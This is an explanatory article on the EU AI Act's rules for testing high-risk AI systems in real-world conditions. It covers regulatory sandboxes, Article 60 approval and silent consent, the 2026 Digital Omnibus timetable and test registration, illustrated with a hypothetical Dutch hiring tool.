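# Rules for testing AI systems in real-world conditions before market release

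## What real-world testing is and why it has its own rules

Real-world testing is the temporary trial of an AI system on real people, in its intended setting, before the developer sells it or puts it into regular use. A company might run a new hiring tool on a few hundred live job applications. A hospital might let an unfinished program rank the patients in its emergency department while nurses check the ranking. Because such a trial happens before the system has passed its legal checks, some governments have written special rules on who may run one, what participants must agree to, who supervises and how long it may last. The European Union put its rules into the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which it adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026.

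Developers want such trials because laboratory tests cannot show how people will react to a system. The maker of the hiring tool can run it on ten thousand old applications and count how often its ranking agrees with what recruiters decided at the time. But this cannot show whether recruiters will stop reading the applications at the bottom of the list, or whether applicants will learn which phrases raise a score. A live trial can, but it can also harm applicants. If the tool marks down people with gaps in their careers, some of them will miss an interview before anyone notices, and before the maker has completed its *conformity assessment*, the pre-release check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The maker often cannot complete that check before the trial, because the trial supplies part of the evidence for it.

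The EU allows these trials before the full assessment, subject to conditions. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such regime; Parliament and Council added it during the negotiations. A legislature could instead forbid the trials, but then systems would first reach real users when they were released to everyone. Treating the trials as ordinary laboratory research would leave participants with little protection specific to AI. Treating them as sales and requiring the full assessment first would be circular, because the assessment relies on evidence from the trial.

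### Release, and who is responsible for it

Most of the Act's duties begin at *market release*, which can happen in two ways. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definitions. A company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU in the course of business, whether for payment or free, for example by offering a hiring tool to employers. A system goes into service when someone supplies it for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or starts using it in-house for its intended purpose, as a hospital does when it begins to sort patients with a program its own engineers wrote.

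The software firm is the *provider*, meaning the person or body that develops a system or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. An employer that screens applicants with the tool is a *deployer*, meaning a person or body that uses a system under its own authority. The hospital is both a provider and a deployer.

The hiring tool is also a *high-risk AI system*, the category to which the Act applies its strict requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking or asylum decisions. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as medical device software that warns of a dangerous heart rhythm. Annex I lists those product laws in two sections. The AI Act applies directly to products under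 Section A, which include medical devices, toys and lifts. For products under Section B, which include cars, aircraft and (since July 2026) machinery, it applies mostly through the product's own law.

A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build their own systems on. The large language model behind ChatGPT is an example. If the software firm builds its hiring tool on such a model, the tool is the system and the model is a component of it. The testing rules cover systems with a particular intended purpose, so they fit general-purpose models badly.

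### What counts as a real-world test

Under Article 3(57), a real-world test must be temporary, must use the system for the purpose its provider intends, and must take place outside laboratories and simulations. Its aim must be to collect reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. This definition excludes open-ended pilots and, on a strict reading, free previews whose real aim is to win customers.

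Under the last part of the definition, a test of this kind does not count as market release if it meets all the conditions of Article 57, on sandboxes, or Article 60, on tests outside them. The provider can then test the system with real people without a finished conformity assessment. If the provider misses a condition, it loses this exemption, and an authority could treat the test as a market release.

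In July 2026 the legislators added Article 60a for tests of Section B products such as cars, but they did not update the definition of real-world testing, which still names only Articles 57 and 60. Article 60a borrows most but not all of Article 60's conditions, so a car maker that follows it exactly does not strictly meet the definition. The oversight may matter little in practice, since the Act's high-risk requirements do not bind Section B products directly.

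Real-world testing needs its own rules partly because the Act has almost no rules for other testing. Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. The exempt work must still comply with other EU law, such as data protection law. According to the AI Act Explorer's text of recital 25, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purposes, legislators wanted the exemption to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, on tests outside a sandbox, most clearly explains their concern about real-world tests. Such tests can affect individuals, who therefore need guarantees, including informed consent.

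The rules therefore apply once testing involves people outside the laboratory, however mature the software is. The hiring tool is exempt while its makers run it on archived applications, but regulated once they run the same version on live ones. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a firm that plans to market its system cannot rely on that exemption.

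### Two older models: the clinical trial and the financial sandbox

Much of the language that protects participants comes from medicine. Before a drug company gives an unlicensed medicine to patients, it writes a protocol describing the trial's aims and method, submits it to a regulator and an ethics committee, and asks each patient for informed consent. It also plans how to stop the trial if patients come to harm. The AI Act uses the medical word "subject" for a person who takes part in a test, and its definition of informed consent follows the one in the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 almost word for word. Instead of a protocol, the provider writes a *real-world testing plan*, which sets out the test's aims, method, place, population, duration and monitoring. Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. After a serious incident, such as a death or grave damage to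 someone's health, the provider must reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test. A drug needs a licence before sale, so regulators will examine it again after the trial. Most Annex III systems, however, need no outside approval for release, because their providers assess conformity themselves; only biometric systems on that list can require an outside assessor. An authority may therefore examine a hiring tool only once before release, when the provider applies to test it.

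The other model is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a firm builds and tests an innovative product for a limited time under a public authority's supervision. Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a 2026 briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016, though the Philippine central bank had tried something similar with mobile money in 2004. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) saw that a start-up might need a full licence to serve even a handful of trial customers. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* proposed to the Treasury a "safe space" in which firms could test without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists the tools as restricted authorisation, waivers of particular rules, individual guidance, and letters promising no enforcement action.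 In exchange, the FCA worked out safeguards for each test, such as extra capital or a second look at automated investment advice by a qualified human adviser. The FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority outlines lessons learned*, a statement on the first year, counts 146 applications from June 2016 onwards, of which the regulator accepted 50, and 41 went on to testing. The AI Act keeps the supervision and part of the relief. A provider that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines, though it stays liable for any damage it causes. That relief matters less than it did in finance, where the sandbox spared firms a full licence at the start, because the AI Act seldom requires a licence.

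### Inside or outside a sandbox

These two predecessors correspond roughly to the two routes in the Act. The authority gives advice on tests inside a sandbox, but it mainly approves and inspects tests outside one, which are quicker to arrange.

| | Inside a regulatory sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Main articles | 57 to 59 | 60 and 61; 60a for Section B products |
| Systems | Innovative AI systems that the authority admits | High-risk systems under Annex III or Section A of Annex I; Section B products where a Member State has chosen to allow it |
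| Governing document | Sandbox plan, which provider and authority agree and which incorporates any real-world testing plan | Real-world testing plan, which the authority must approve (for Section B, agree with the provider) |
| Duration | A period suited to the project, which the authority may extend | Six months, with one possible extension of six more |
| What the provider gets | Guidance, an exit report recording what it did and learned, and protection from fines | Permission to test before the conformity assessment |

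### The timetable, and why anyone would apply now

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act began to apply. Legislators postponed the core of the high-risk regime because technical standards and national authorities were running late, but they did not postpone the testing rules. The amended Article 113 sets the following dates.

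| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, including the rules on real-world testing |
| 2 August 2027 | Every Member State must have a working sandbox, its own or a shared one (the original deadline was 2 August 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements and duties begin for Annex III systems |
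| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements and duties begin for Annex I systems |

The order of these dates is awkward. A provider that wants to try its hiring tool on live applicants under Article 60 must already submit a plan, register the test, obtain consent and finish within the time limit. Approval temporarily exempts the provider from the high-risk requirements, but those do not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. Until then, the provider can release the same tool to any number of employers without meeting them.

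Early release has a lasting advantage as well. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully released even one unit before that date may go on selling the same type and model with no additional certification. This could benefit a firm that skips Article 60 and lends its tool to one employer for three months. Article 3(57) would not protect such a pilot, so it may count as putting the system into service, which in 2026 or 2027 could secure the grace period for the firm. An authority might answer that the pilot was an unlawful test and not a lawful release. The text does not settle the point, so relying on this argument would be risky.

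The legal case for seeking approval is weak at present for a private company with a nearly finished Annex III product. It is stronger for some other providers. The postponement does not change the EU's medical-device law, so the maker of a diagnostic system still cannot skip the trial to reach patients early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of when they were released, so their providers get only a limited reprieve. A firm that redesigns its product after 2027 will lose the grace period at that point. Many AI developers revise their systems often, so the grace period may not protect them for long. Data from a well-run test would help with the conformity assessment they will face later.

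Some evidence suggests that providers will volunteer before they have to. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025, and Marcelin reports that it began with 12 high-risk systems, before any high-risk duties applied. Twelve systems in one country is limited evidence. Their providers had also joined a programme in which a regulator explained the law to them, which is more attractive than the approval and inspections of Article 60.

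That kind of help is most useful while the technical standards are missing, because a test can't verify conformity without something to measure against. But a Member State may wait until 2 August 2027 to open its sandbox, four months before the duties for hiring tools begin. A provider that entered that day and ran a six-month test before releasing anything would finish in February 2028, too late for the grace period.

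## How a regulatory sandbox works in the European Union

A firm that wants to use a national sandbox applies to the authority that runs it. If selected, the firm agrees a plan with the authority, works under supervision for a limited time, and leaves with a report on what it did. Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act contain the main rules, and Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission adopted that regulation on 10 November 2026, less than nine months before every Member State must have a sandbox open. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation, reproduces the regulation's recitals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) is a December 2025 draft that never had legal force but described several steps in detail. Comparing it with the final recitals shows what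 the Commission changed.

### Application and selection

The maker of the hiring tool does not seem to be limited to sandboxes in its home country. Recital 6 opens the sandboxes to any provider within the AI Act's scope, and recital 16 gives small firms priority if they have a registered office or branch anywhere in the Union. The draft admitted systems not yet on the market and released systems due for a substantial modification, so a firm that had sold an early version could still bring in a redesigned one. A provider may apply jointly with a deployer, which suits the hiring tool's maker because it needs an employer with real vacancies.

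Under recital 14 in Europalov's text, the authority weighs five things:

- whether the project faces a real regulatory or practical difficulty, such as an unclear legal requirement or the lack of anywhere to test
- how much the authority and the wider sector would learn from it
- what it would contribute to the public interest, which can include the competitiveness of European AI
- how mature the proposal is
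- how innovative the system is

A firm that mainly wants the Act explained to it has a weak case for admission to a sandbox. A maker of hiring tools has a stronger case if it cannot work out how a recruiter should oversee several thousand rankings a day, because other makers will have the same problem. The innovation criterion is broad. An ordinary ranking method can qualify if the firm applies it in a new field or if the safeguards are new, for example a better way to detect discrimination.

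The authority may also consider its own staffing, so it can reject a good project if it has nobody to supervise it. Article 58 requires the authority to answer within three months. A rejected applicant can appeal under national procedures, which under recital 15 should include at least a hearing, access to the file and reasons for the decision. Small firms take part free of charge unless the project causes exceptional costs, and the authority must warn them of those in advance. Larger firms may have to pay the actual cost of supervision.

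### The sandbox plan

The firm and the authority next agree on a *sandbox plan*, which sets out the aims of the project, the safeguards against risk and the help the authority will give. The European Commission's draft also required the plan to state an end date and whether the system processes personal data, list the legal requirements the project would examine and, where the risks warranted it, describe how the firm would report serious incidents. Under the draft, both sides had to agree to any later change.

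The most important part of the plan is the choice of legal requirements it covers. If the plan for the hiring tool covers human oversight and data quality but not cybersecurity, the firm will get no guidance on cybersecurity. The draft also made participants responsible for complying with any EU law that the sandbox did not supervise.

Many sandbox projects will never involve live applicants, and the firm might spend its whole stay on archived data and documentation. If it does want a live test, Article 58 requires the authority to agree specific terms with it, including safeguards such as the applicants' consent. The Digital Omnibus added a requirement that the sandbox plan incorporate the real-world testing plan. Recital 23 of the European Union's amending regulation presents this as a procedural simplification. The firm negotiates one document with one authority. Any change to the live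 test automatically changes the sandbox plan, which the firm must follow to keep its protection from fines.

### Supervision and suspension

During the project, the authority must help the firm identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test remedies and judge whether they work. Other regulators take part when the project involves their field. For example, the hiring tool has to process personal data, so the data protection authority supervises that part of the work.

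The authority keeps all its ordinary powers to investigate and correct. Under Article 57(11), set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, any significant risk that emerges must be adequately mitigated. If the live test showed that the tool marks down applicants with career gaps, the firm would first try to remove the effect, perhaps by hiding employment dates from the model and having a recruiter re-read the rejected applications. The authority may suspend the test or the firm's participation under Article 57(11), temporarily or permanently, only if no effective mitigation is possible. It must then inform the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The draft would have let an authority treat a breach of the plan as a case where mitigation is impossible, and would have let a participant request suspension itself, with reasons.

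Article 57(11) also requires authorities to use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation. The same authority therefore both advises firms and supervises them. An official who spent two months designing a safeguard with a firm may be slow to conclude that it has failed, but will know the system far better than an inspector who sees only a file. Involving other regulators reduces the risk of such reluctance a little, because they did not choose the project and are not responsible for the sandbox's success.

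### What the firm takes away

When the project ends, the authority writes the exit report and, if the firm asks, supplies *written proof* of the activities the firm completed successfully. In the draft, the written proof was a short record showing other authorities what the firm did, which legal requirements the project evaluated, and whether the project was completed. The exit report also covered the legal questions that came up, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, and methods that others could copy. The draft gave the authority two months to deliver the exit report.

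Market surveillance authorities and *notified bodies*, the independent organisations that certify some products before sale, must take both documents positively into account to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". This helps the maker of a medical device, who has to convince a notified body. It helps the maker of the hiring tool much less, because no outside body has to assess that tool. The exit report is useful to that firm mainly as evidence if a market surveillance authority questions the tool after release.

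Under Recital 20, leaving a sandbox is not an approval to release the system, and it does not create a *presumption of conformity*, which would oblige authorities to treat the system as compliant unless they could show otherwise. A firm can get this presumption by applying harmonised standards, the official technical standards that translate the Act's requirements into engineering terms, once these exist and the Commission has published their references. A firm that spends a year in a sandbox therefore has a weaker legal position than one that follows a published standard on its own.

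The protection from fines for participants who act in good faith is more valuable in principle, since breaches of most duties under the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. If another regulator actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on complying with the law it enforces, the protection also covers fines under that law. The hiring-tool firm therefore has a strong reason to involve the data protection authority, since fines under data protection law can be even larger.

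The protection from fines seems to cover only what happens during the project, so the firm is probably as exposed as any other once it releases the tool. An authority can still order a correction, and the firm stays liable for damage, for instance to an applicant who loses a job opportunity because of a faulty ranking. The high-risk duties for hiring tools begin only in December 2027, so a firm that finishes before then would have risked few fines under the Act even without the protection.

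### Reusing personal data

Article 59 gives some participants a legal justification, available only in a sandbox, for reusing personal data collected for another purpose. They must meet every condition on a long list. EU data protection law otherwise restricts such reuse. For example, a hospital that recorded patients' symptoms in order to treat them needs a separate justification to train software on the records.

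The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five fields: public safety and health; the environment and climate; sustainable energy; transport and critical infrastructure; or the quality of public administration and services. The data must be necessary to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for that purpose. The hospital has a plausible case if it needs to check that its triage program works equally well for elderly patients, and anonymisation would strip out the medical histories the check requires. The private hiring tool falls outside all five fields, so its maker cannot use Article 59 to train on an employer's old applications.

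Once the data is in the sandbox, the provider must keep it in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can access. The provider must monitor for high risks to the people concerned and be able to stop the processing. It may not share personal data created in the sandbox outside it, and it must delete the data when participation or the retention period ends. The authority publishes a short summary of the project, with exceptions for sensitive police, border and asylum work. Criminal law enforcement bodies also need a specific basis in EU or national law to process the data.

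The most restrictive condition in Article 59 is that the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people whose data is used. The hospital can therefore rely on the article to prepare for a real-world test by training its program on data from last year's patients. It cannot rely on the article for the test itself, when the program starts to rank people now in the emergency department. For that, it needs an ordinary legal basis under data protection law.

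### What the final rules changed

The Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline for national sandboxes and required the Commission to add rules on governance, including the role of data protection authorities. This change in the law is one reason the implementing regulation differs from the draft.

| Point | Draft, December 2025 | Recitals of the adopted regulation, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
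| The AI Office's own sandbox | Outside the scope | Within the scope |
| Common templates | Authorities take them into account | Authorities apply them, and adjust them only where strictly necessary |
| Fees for public bodies | No special terms | The same terms as for small firms |
| Other regulators | A data protection authority | Also authorities for fundamental rights and for access to data, where relevant |
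| Notified bodies | Firms encouraged to talk to them in parallel | May take part, if this does not compromise their own tasks |
| Live tests of Section B products | Member States enable them, within the Act's limits | Only once the product's own law contains the Act's high-risk requirements |

According to Recital 27 of the amending regulation, laws on products such as cars are expected to incorporate the high-risk requirements "in due course". Until they do, a car maker cannot run a live test inside an AI sandbox. It may be able to run one outside a sandbox, because Article 60a already lets Member States authorise such tests if they choose. Products that can kill people could therefore be tested first under the route with less guidance.

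The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on the draft on 6 March 2026. The adopted recitals record that opinion and give data protection and fundamental-rights authorities a clearer role. It is uncertain how much the EDPS's comments contributed to this change. Four months after the comments, the Omnibus rewrote the provision on data protection authorities and required detailed rules on their involvement, so the Commission would have had to expand this part anyway. The draft had also left a space for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, but the final recitals mention only the EDPS.

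### The AI Office's sandbox

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office set up a sandbox at EU level. This sandbox may admit the systems that Article 75(1) places under the Office's supervision. According to recital 31 of the Omnibus, these are systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's own developer or a company in the same group. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the product and its underlying models. A hiring tool that a small firm builds on OpenAI's model stays with the national sandboxes. Exceptions apply where a specialised national regulator already supervises the sector. Recital 32 gives the Commission similar powers over AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, and such systems are probably eligible for the EU-level sandbox too.

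This sandbox is optional, as the adopted article uses only the word "may". The article also sets no start date, although at the proposal stage the law firm CMS expected the AI Office to operate the sandbox from 2028. Small firms and those that have just outgrown the small-firm definition get priority, but this may have little effect because few companies of that size train their own general-purpose models. The more interesting use would be to have a regulator examine the largest developers' products before release, but those developers can't be made to apply.

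### Practice so far

Spain is still the main source of experience. It created its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and later admitted the 12 high-risk systems already mentioned. In December 2025, as Marcelin reports, the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA drew on that work to publish guidelines on how to comply with the Act. The guidelines are probably more useful to most companies than the sandbox itself, because firms that never entered it can use them too. The Spanish project is good evidence that a regulator can turn a few cases into general advice. However, the guidelines predate the Omnibus and the sandbox ran without the common procedure that now applies, so the project provides little evidence of how the new rules on selection and exit reports will work.

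Only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025, according to a count by the European Parliament's research service cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Five Member States were setting one up, four had declared an intention to do so and 16 had communicated no plans. These figures account for only 26 of the 27 Member States. The count is more than a year old, and the number of working sandboxes has probably risen since, but the postponement removed the pressure to open them in summer 2026.

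Some authorities have run pilots before opening a sandbox. In Germany, the digital ministry of the state of Hesse worked with the Federal Network Agency and the federal data protection commissioner on a pilot to test the conditions for a sandbox (Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen, 2026). EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that helps Member States prepare their sandboxes, has also organised pilots. Recital 6 encourages them even where a country has not yet formally named its authorities. Pilots can expose confusing forms and gaps between agencies, but they can't show whether a notified body will give weight to a real exit report, which is what a firm deciding whether to apply most needs to know.

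### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, argues that Member States face three main problems with sandboxes: having the capacity to run them, coordinating them, and attracting firms, whose participation is voluntary.

Capacity is the hardest problem to fix by legislation. Article 57 already obliges Member States to give their authorities sufficient resources, but officials who can assess both a machine-learning model and its legal position are expensive and in demand elsewhere. *Policy Brief AI Regulatory Sandbox*, from the German research institute appliedAI Institute, recommends a separate resource strategy and interdisciplinary teams that work closely with outside experts. Joint sandboxes would let small countries share staff. Even so, if all 27 Member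 States ran a sandbox the size of Spain's, they would supervise only 324 systems between them. Sandboxes of that size can teach regulators about typical problems, but they are too small to be the normal way for high-risk systems to reach the market.

Ahern warns that national sandboxes could interpret the same Act differently and that firms might then choose among them, which Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. A company that makes hiring tools, for example, might pick the country whose officials require the least evidence of human oversight. The implementing regulation is partly a response to this risk. It sets common selection criteria, and its firmer rules on templates leave less room for national variation. But a template only standardizes the questions authorities ask, so two authorities using the same form can still disagree about whether a recruiter who glances at a ranking for four seconds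 is overseeing it.

An exit report is not an approval, so an authority in another country can still examine the tool after release and find it unlawful. This limits what a firm can gain by choosing a lenient sandbox. However, the Commission also wants mutual recognition of sandbox results, and the more weight other countries give to an exit report, the more a firm gains by getting one from a lenient authority. The protection from fines adds to the incentive, since it depends on following the guidance of whichever authority the firm chose. The risk that firms will seek out lenient sandboxes is theoretical for now, because they have so few to choose from. It would make sense for the Commission and the European AI Board, where the Member States coordinate their work on the Act, to compare exit reports on similar systems as soon as several sandboxes have produced them.

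Ahern's third point may be the most serious. A participant shows a regulator its unfinished product but gets no relaxation of the law and no presumption of conformity, while a competitor can skip the sandbox and follow the standards. Confidentiality is another concern. Officials must protect confidential information and can publish a full exit report only if the firm agrees. But the European Commission's draft allowed an authority to publish key findings, and presumed that information was open to disclosure unless the sandbox plan marked it as confidential, so a firm would have had to identify its secrets before the work began.

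Justo Hidalgo, head of AI at the Spanish digital-industry association Adigital, argues in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* (2026) that a common sandbox architecture would give firms better support in meeting the rules without loosening them, and would help institutions learn from supervision. This argument is persuasive while harmonised standards are missing, but it will be less so when they arrive. The sandbox will then mainly suit unusual systems that the standards do not fit, and small firms that cannot afford consultants.

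*Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, makes a different criticism. It describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and argues that this makes the law less stable. The criticism has some merit, since legislators rewrote the sandbox rules in July 2026, before most countries had applied them once. But they did so because standards and authorities were not ready on time, not because of anything learned in a sandbox. If exit reports led regulators to publish steadier interpretations, sandboxes would make the law more predictable.

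Governments are also extending the idea beyond AI. On 4 December 2026 the Member States agreed a Council Recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), citing the Council's statement, reports that it sets minimum elements for a shared framework and recommends that governments limit paperwork. The Commission proposed the text on 9 September without an impact assessment, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note on the proposal. The Recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The sandboxes in the proposal can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which AI Act sandboxes do not offer. The implementing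 regulation does not affect such schemes, so some firms may want to use both. The maker of a delivery robot could seek an exemption from a national traffic rule in one sandbox and guidance on the AI Act in another.

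## Testing outside a sandbox: who may test and how approval works

A provider that can't or doesn't want to join a sandbox can apply to test its system under Article 60. It receives no guidance or protection from fines. But the authority has 30 days to answer, compared with three months for a sandbox application, and in some countries the provider may start testing if the authority doesn't answer in time.

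Suppose a small firm in Amsterdam makes the hiring tool, which ranks CVs. It wants to test the tool on 2,000 job applicants at a supermarket chain, a logistics company and an insurer, all in the Netherlands. It hopes to begin on 1 March 2027.

### Which systems qualify

The firm qualifies because Annex III lists hiring. Until July 2026, Article 60 covered only the AI systems listed in Annex III, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. The Digital Omnibus added the products in Section A of Annex I, so makers of medical devices and lifts can now apply too.

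The amendment gives those makers a new permission but removes none of their existing duties. Recital 26 of the European Union's amending regulation leaves other law on product testing in place, and Article 60(3) does the same for ethical review. A company that makes heart-rhythm software must still obtain whatever approval medical-device law requires for a clinical study. Article 60 does not merge the procedures or align their deadlines, so the company could have its AI approval within a month and then wait much longer for an ethics committee's decision.

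Only a provider or prospective provider may apply for approval. The supermarket chain cannot apply to test somebody else's tool, though it can join the firm's test as a partner. The test must take place before market release and cannot involve a practice that Article 5 bans, such as using software to infer employees' emotions at work (with narrow exceptions). Article 60 does not cover systems that are not high-risk, but their providers hardly need it, since they have no conformity assessment to complete before release.

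### The testing plan

Article 3(53) defines the real-world testing plan by listing what it must describe. The Amsterdam firm might fill it in like this:

| Element | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Find out whether recruiters still read low-ranked applications, and whether the tool marks down people with career gaps |
| Methodology | Recruiters see the ranking for a random half of the applications and work without it on the rest |
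| Geographical scope | The three employers' recruitment offices in the Netherlands |
| Population | 2,000 adult applicants: 1,000 at the supermarket chain, 600 at the logistics company, 400 at the insurer |
| Duration | 1 March to 31 August 2027 |
| Monitoring | A weekly comparison of rejection rates by sex, age and career gap |
| Organisation and conduct | Named recruiters who can overrule the ranking, and a named person who can stop the test |

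The 2,000 are people who have consented, so the employers will have to approach more than that.

It is unclear how much detail each entry needs. Article 60(1) obliges the Commission to specify the contents of the plan in an implementing act, but in early December 2026 there is no sign of one, even in draft. Judging by the recitals that Europalov reproduces, the implementing regulation of 10 November covers only sandboxes. The Commission seems to have had other priorities. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists enforcement against general-purpose models as the top priority and also includes sandboxes and the AI Office's role. The Omnibus abolished several of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts because legislators thought them not strictly necessary. It kept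 this one, so the Commission must still adopt the act, although Article 60 sets no deadline.

The firm can apply without the act, because none of the conditions in Article 60(4) depends on it. But the firm can't know how much detail on monitoring the authority expects.

### Where the plan goes

The firm submits the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. The Dutch government's draft law to implement the AI Act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would give this role for hiring systems to the country's data protection authority. SAIG, a website that covers the Dutch rules, gives 20 April to 1 June 2026 as the dates of the public consultation on the draft.

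If the firm added an employer in Belgium, it would also have to apply to the Belgian authority. Article 60 does not make one country's approval valid in another, so a test in five countries needs five approvals.

It is unclear which authority some providers should apply to. If OpenAI built a hiring tool on its own model, for example, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but Article 60 would still require OpenAI to submit its testing plan to a national authority with no power to supervise it. OpenAI should probably apply to the AI Office, since Recital 33 of the Omnibus gives that office the role of a market surveillance authority for such systems, but the legislators did not change the wording of Article 60(4).

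### Approval and silence

The authority must approve both the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved under Article 60(4)(b). However, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the provider needs an actual authorisation where national law does not provide for tacit approval. Article 60 sets no time limit for that authorisation, so the provider must rely on whatever remedies national law offers for delay.

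This exception may be broader than it looks, because under general Dutch administrative law silence counts as approval only where a specific rule says so. Before treating thirty days of silence as approval, the Amsterdam firm would have to find such a rule in the final implementing law or get written confirmation from the authority. Its lawyer could argue that Article 60 is the specific rule, since EU regulations apply directly. But then the exception would never apply anywhere, which can't be what the legislators meant.

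The 30-day period is also less definite than it seems. The provision refers to "an answer", not a decision, so if an official writes on day 29 to ask how the recruiters will be trained, that arguably counts. Article 60 does not specify whether a new 30 days then begins. An authority might also treat a plan with little detail as incomplete and refuse to start the 30 days. The missing implementing act makes that dispute more likely, because no one has defined a complete plan.

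The case for approval by silence is that delay can ruin a test. If the supermarket chain hires most of its seasonal staff in spring, an approval in June is useless. A large competitor could wait a year, but a small firm might run out of money. The small firm could sue the authority for failing to decide, but the hiring season would be over long before the judgment. Defenders can add that silence replaces only the authority's decision. The firm must still meet every other condition, including consent, and inspectors can arrive unannounced and halt a running test.

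The objection is that an overworked authority may let a test go ahead without anyone having read the plan. For most Annex III systems, that would waste what may be the only official check before release. If an inspector discovers in May that the tool marks people down for career gaps, it will already have assessed hundreds of people.

National authorities may well fail to respond within the 30 days. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because these authorities were running late, but they did not extend the 30-day deadline, which already binds authorities that may have barely opened. There is little direct evidence on their staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit for AI models, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Both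 concern Brussels, and national offices could be better or worse resourced. A count of tests approved because an authority did not respond would be more useful, but Article 60 does not require anyone to keep one.

On balance, silent approval after 30 days is defensible for the hiring tool, where an employer can reopen a rejected application. It is hard to defend for the most sensitive systems, such as a program that assesses asylum claims, which are subject to the same 30-day period. Member States can probably deal with this themselves by recognising silent approval only for some categories of test. An authority that is short of time can also refuse within 30 days and invite the provider to apply again, though this is a crude remedy.

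A provider might also do better if the authority does not review its application, because a silent approval comes with no conditions. The Dutch draft would let the authority attach binding conditions to an explicit approval, such as a cap on the number of applicants in the first month, with fines for breaking them. However, the provider's partners may be less comfortable with a silent approval, and the insurer's lawyers will want to see a letter.

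The Dutch draft also omits Article 60(4), which contains the approval requirement, from its list of offences that can lead to a fine. The list does include breaches of the consent rules and of the duty to report serious incidents during a test. The authority could order an unapproved test to stop, but it could fine the firm only for some other breach, and the high-risk duties for hiring tools don't begin until December 2027.

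### Registration

Before it starts, the firm must also register the test in the EU database for high-risk systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration* sets out the required information:

- an identification number for the test, unique across the EU
- the names and contact details of the firm and the three employers
- a brief description of the tool and its intended purpose
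- a summary of the testing plan
- any suspension or termination of the test, which the firm adds if it happens

Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see test registrations, unless the provider agrees to publication. Without that agreement, a job applicant cannot look up whether an employer is testing software on job-seekers. Visitors to the database could easily miss this restriction, because the landing page of the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes the registry as open to the public except for some security-relevant systems and does not mention tests. In August 2026 the page was still labelled "POC", which presumably stands for proof of concept.

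Providers register tests of systems for police, migration, asylum and border authorities in a secure non-public section of the EU database, and under Article 49(4) they leave out the summary of the test plan. They register tests of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, at national level instead.

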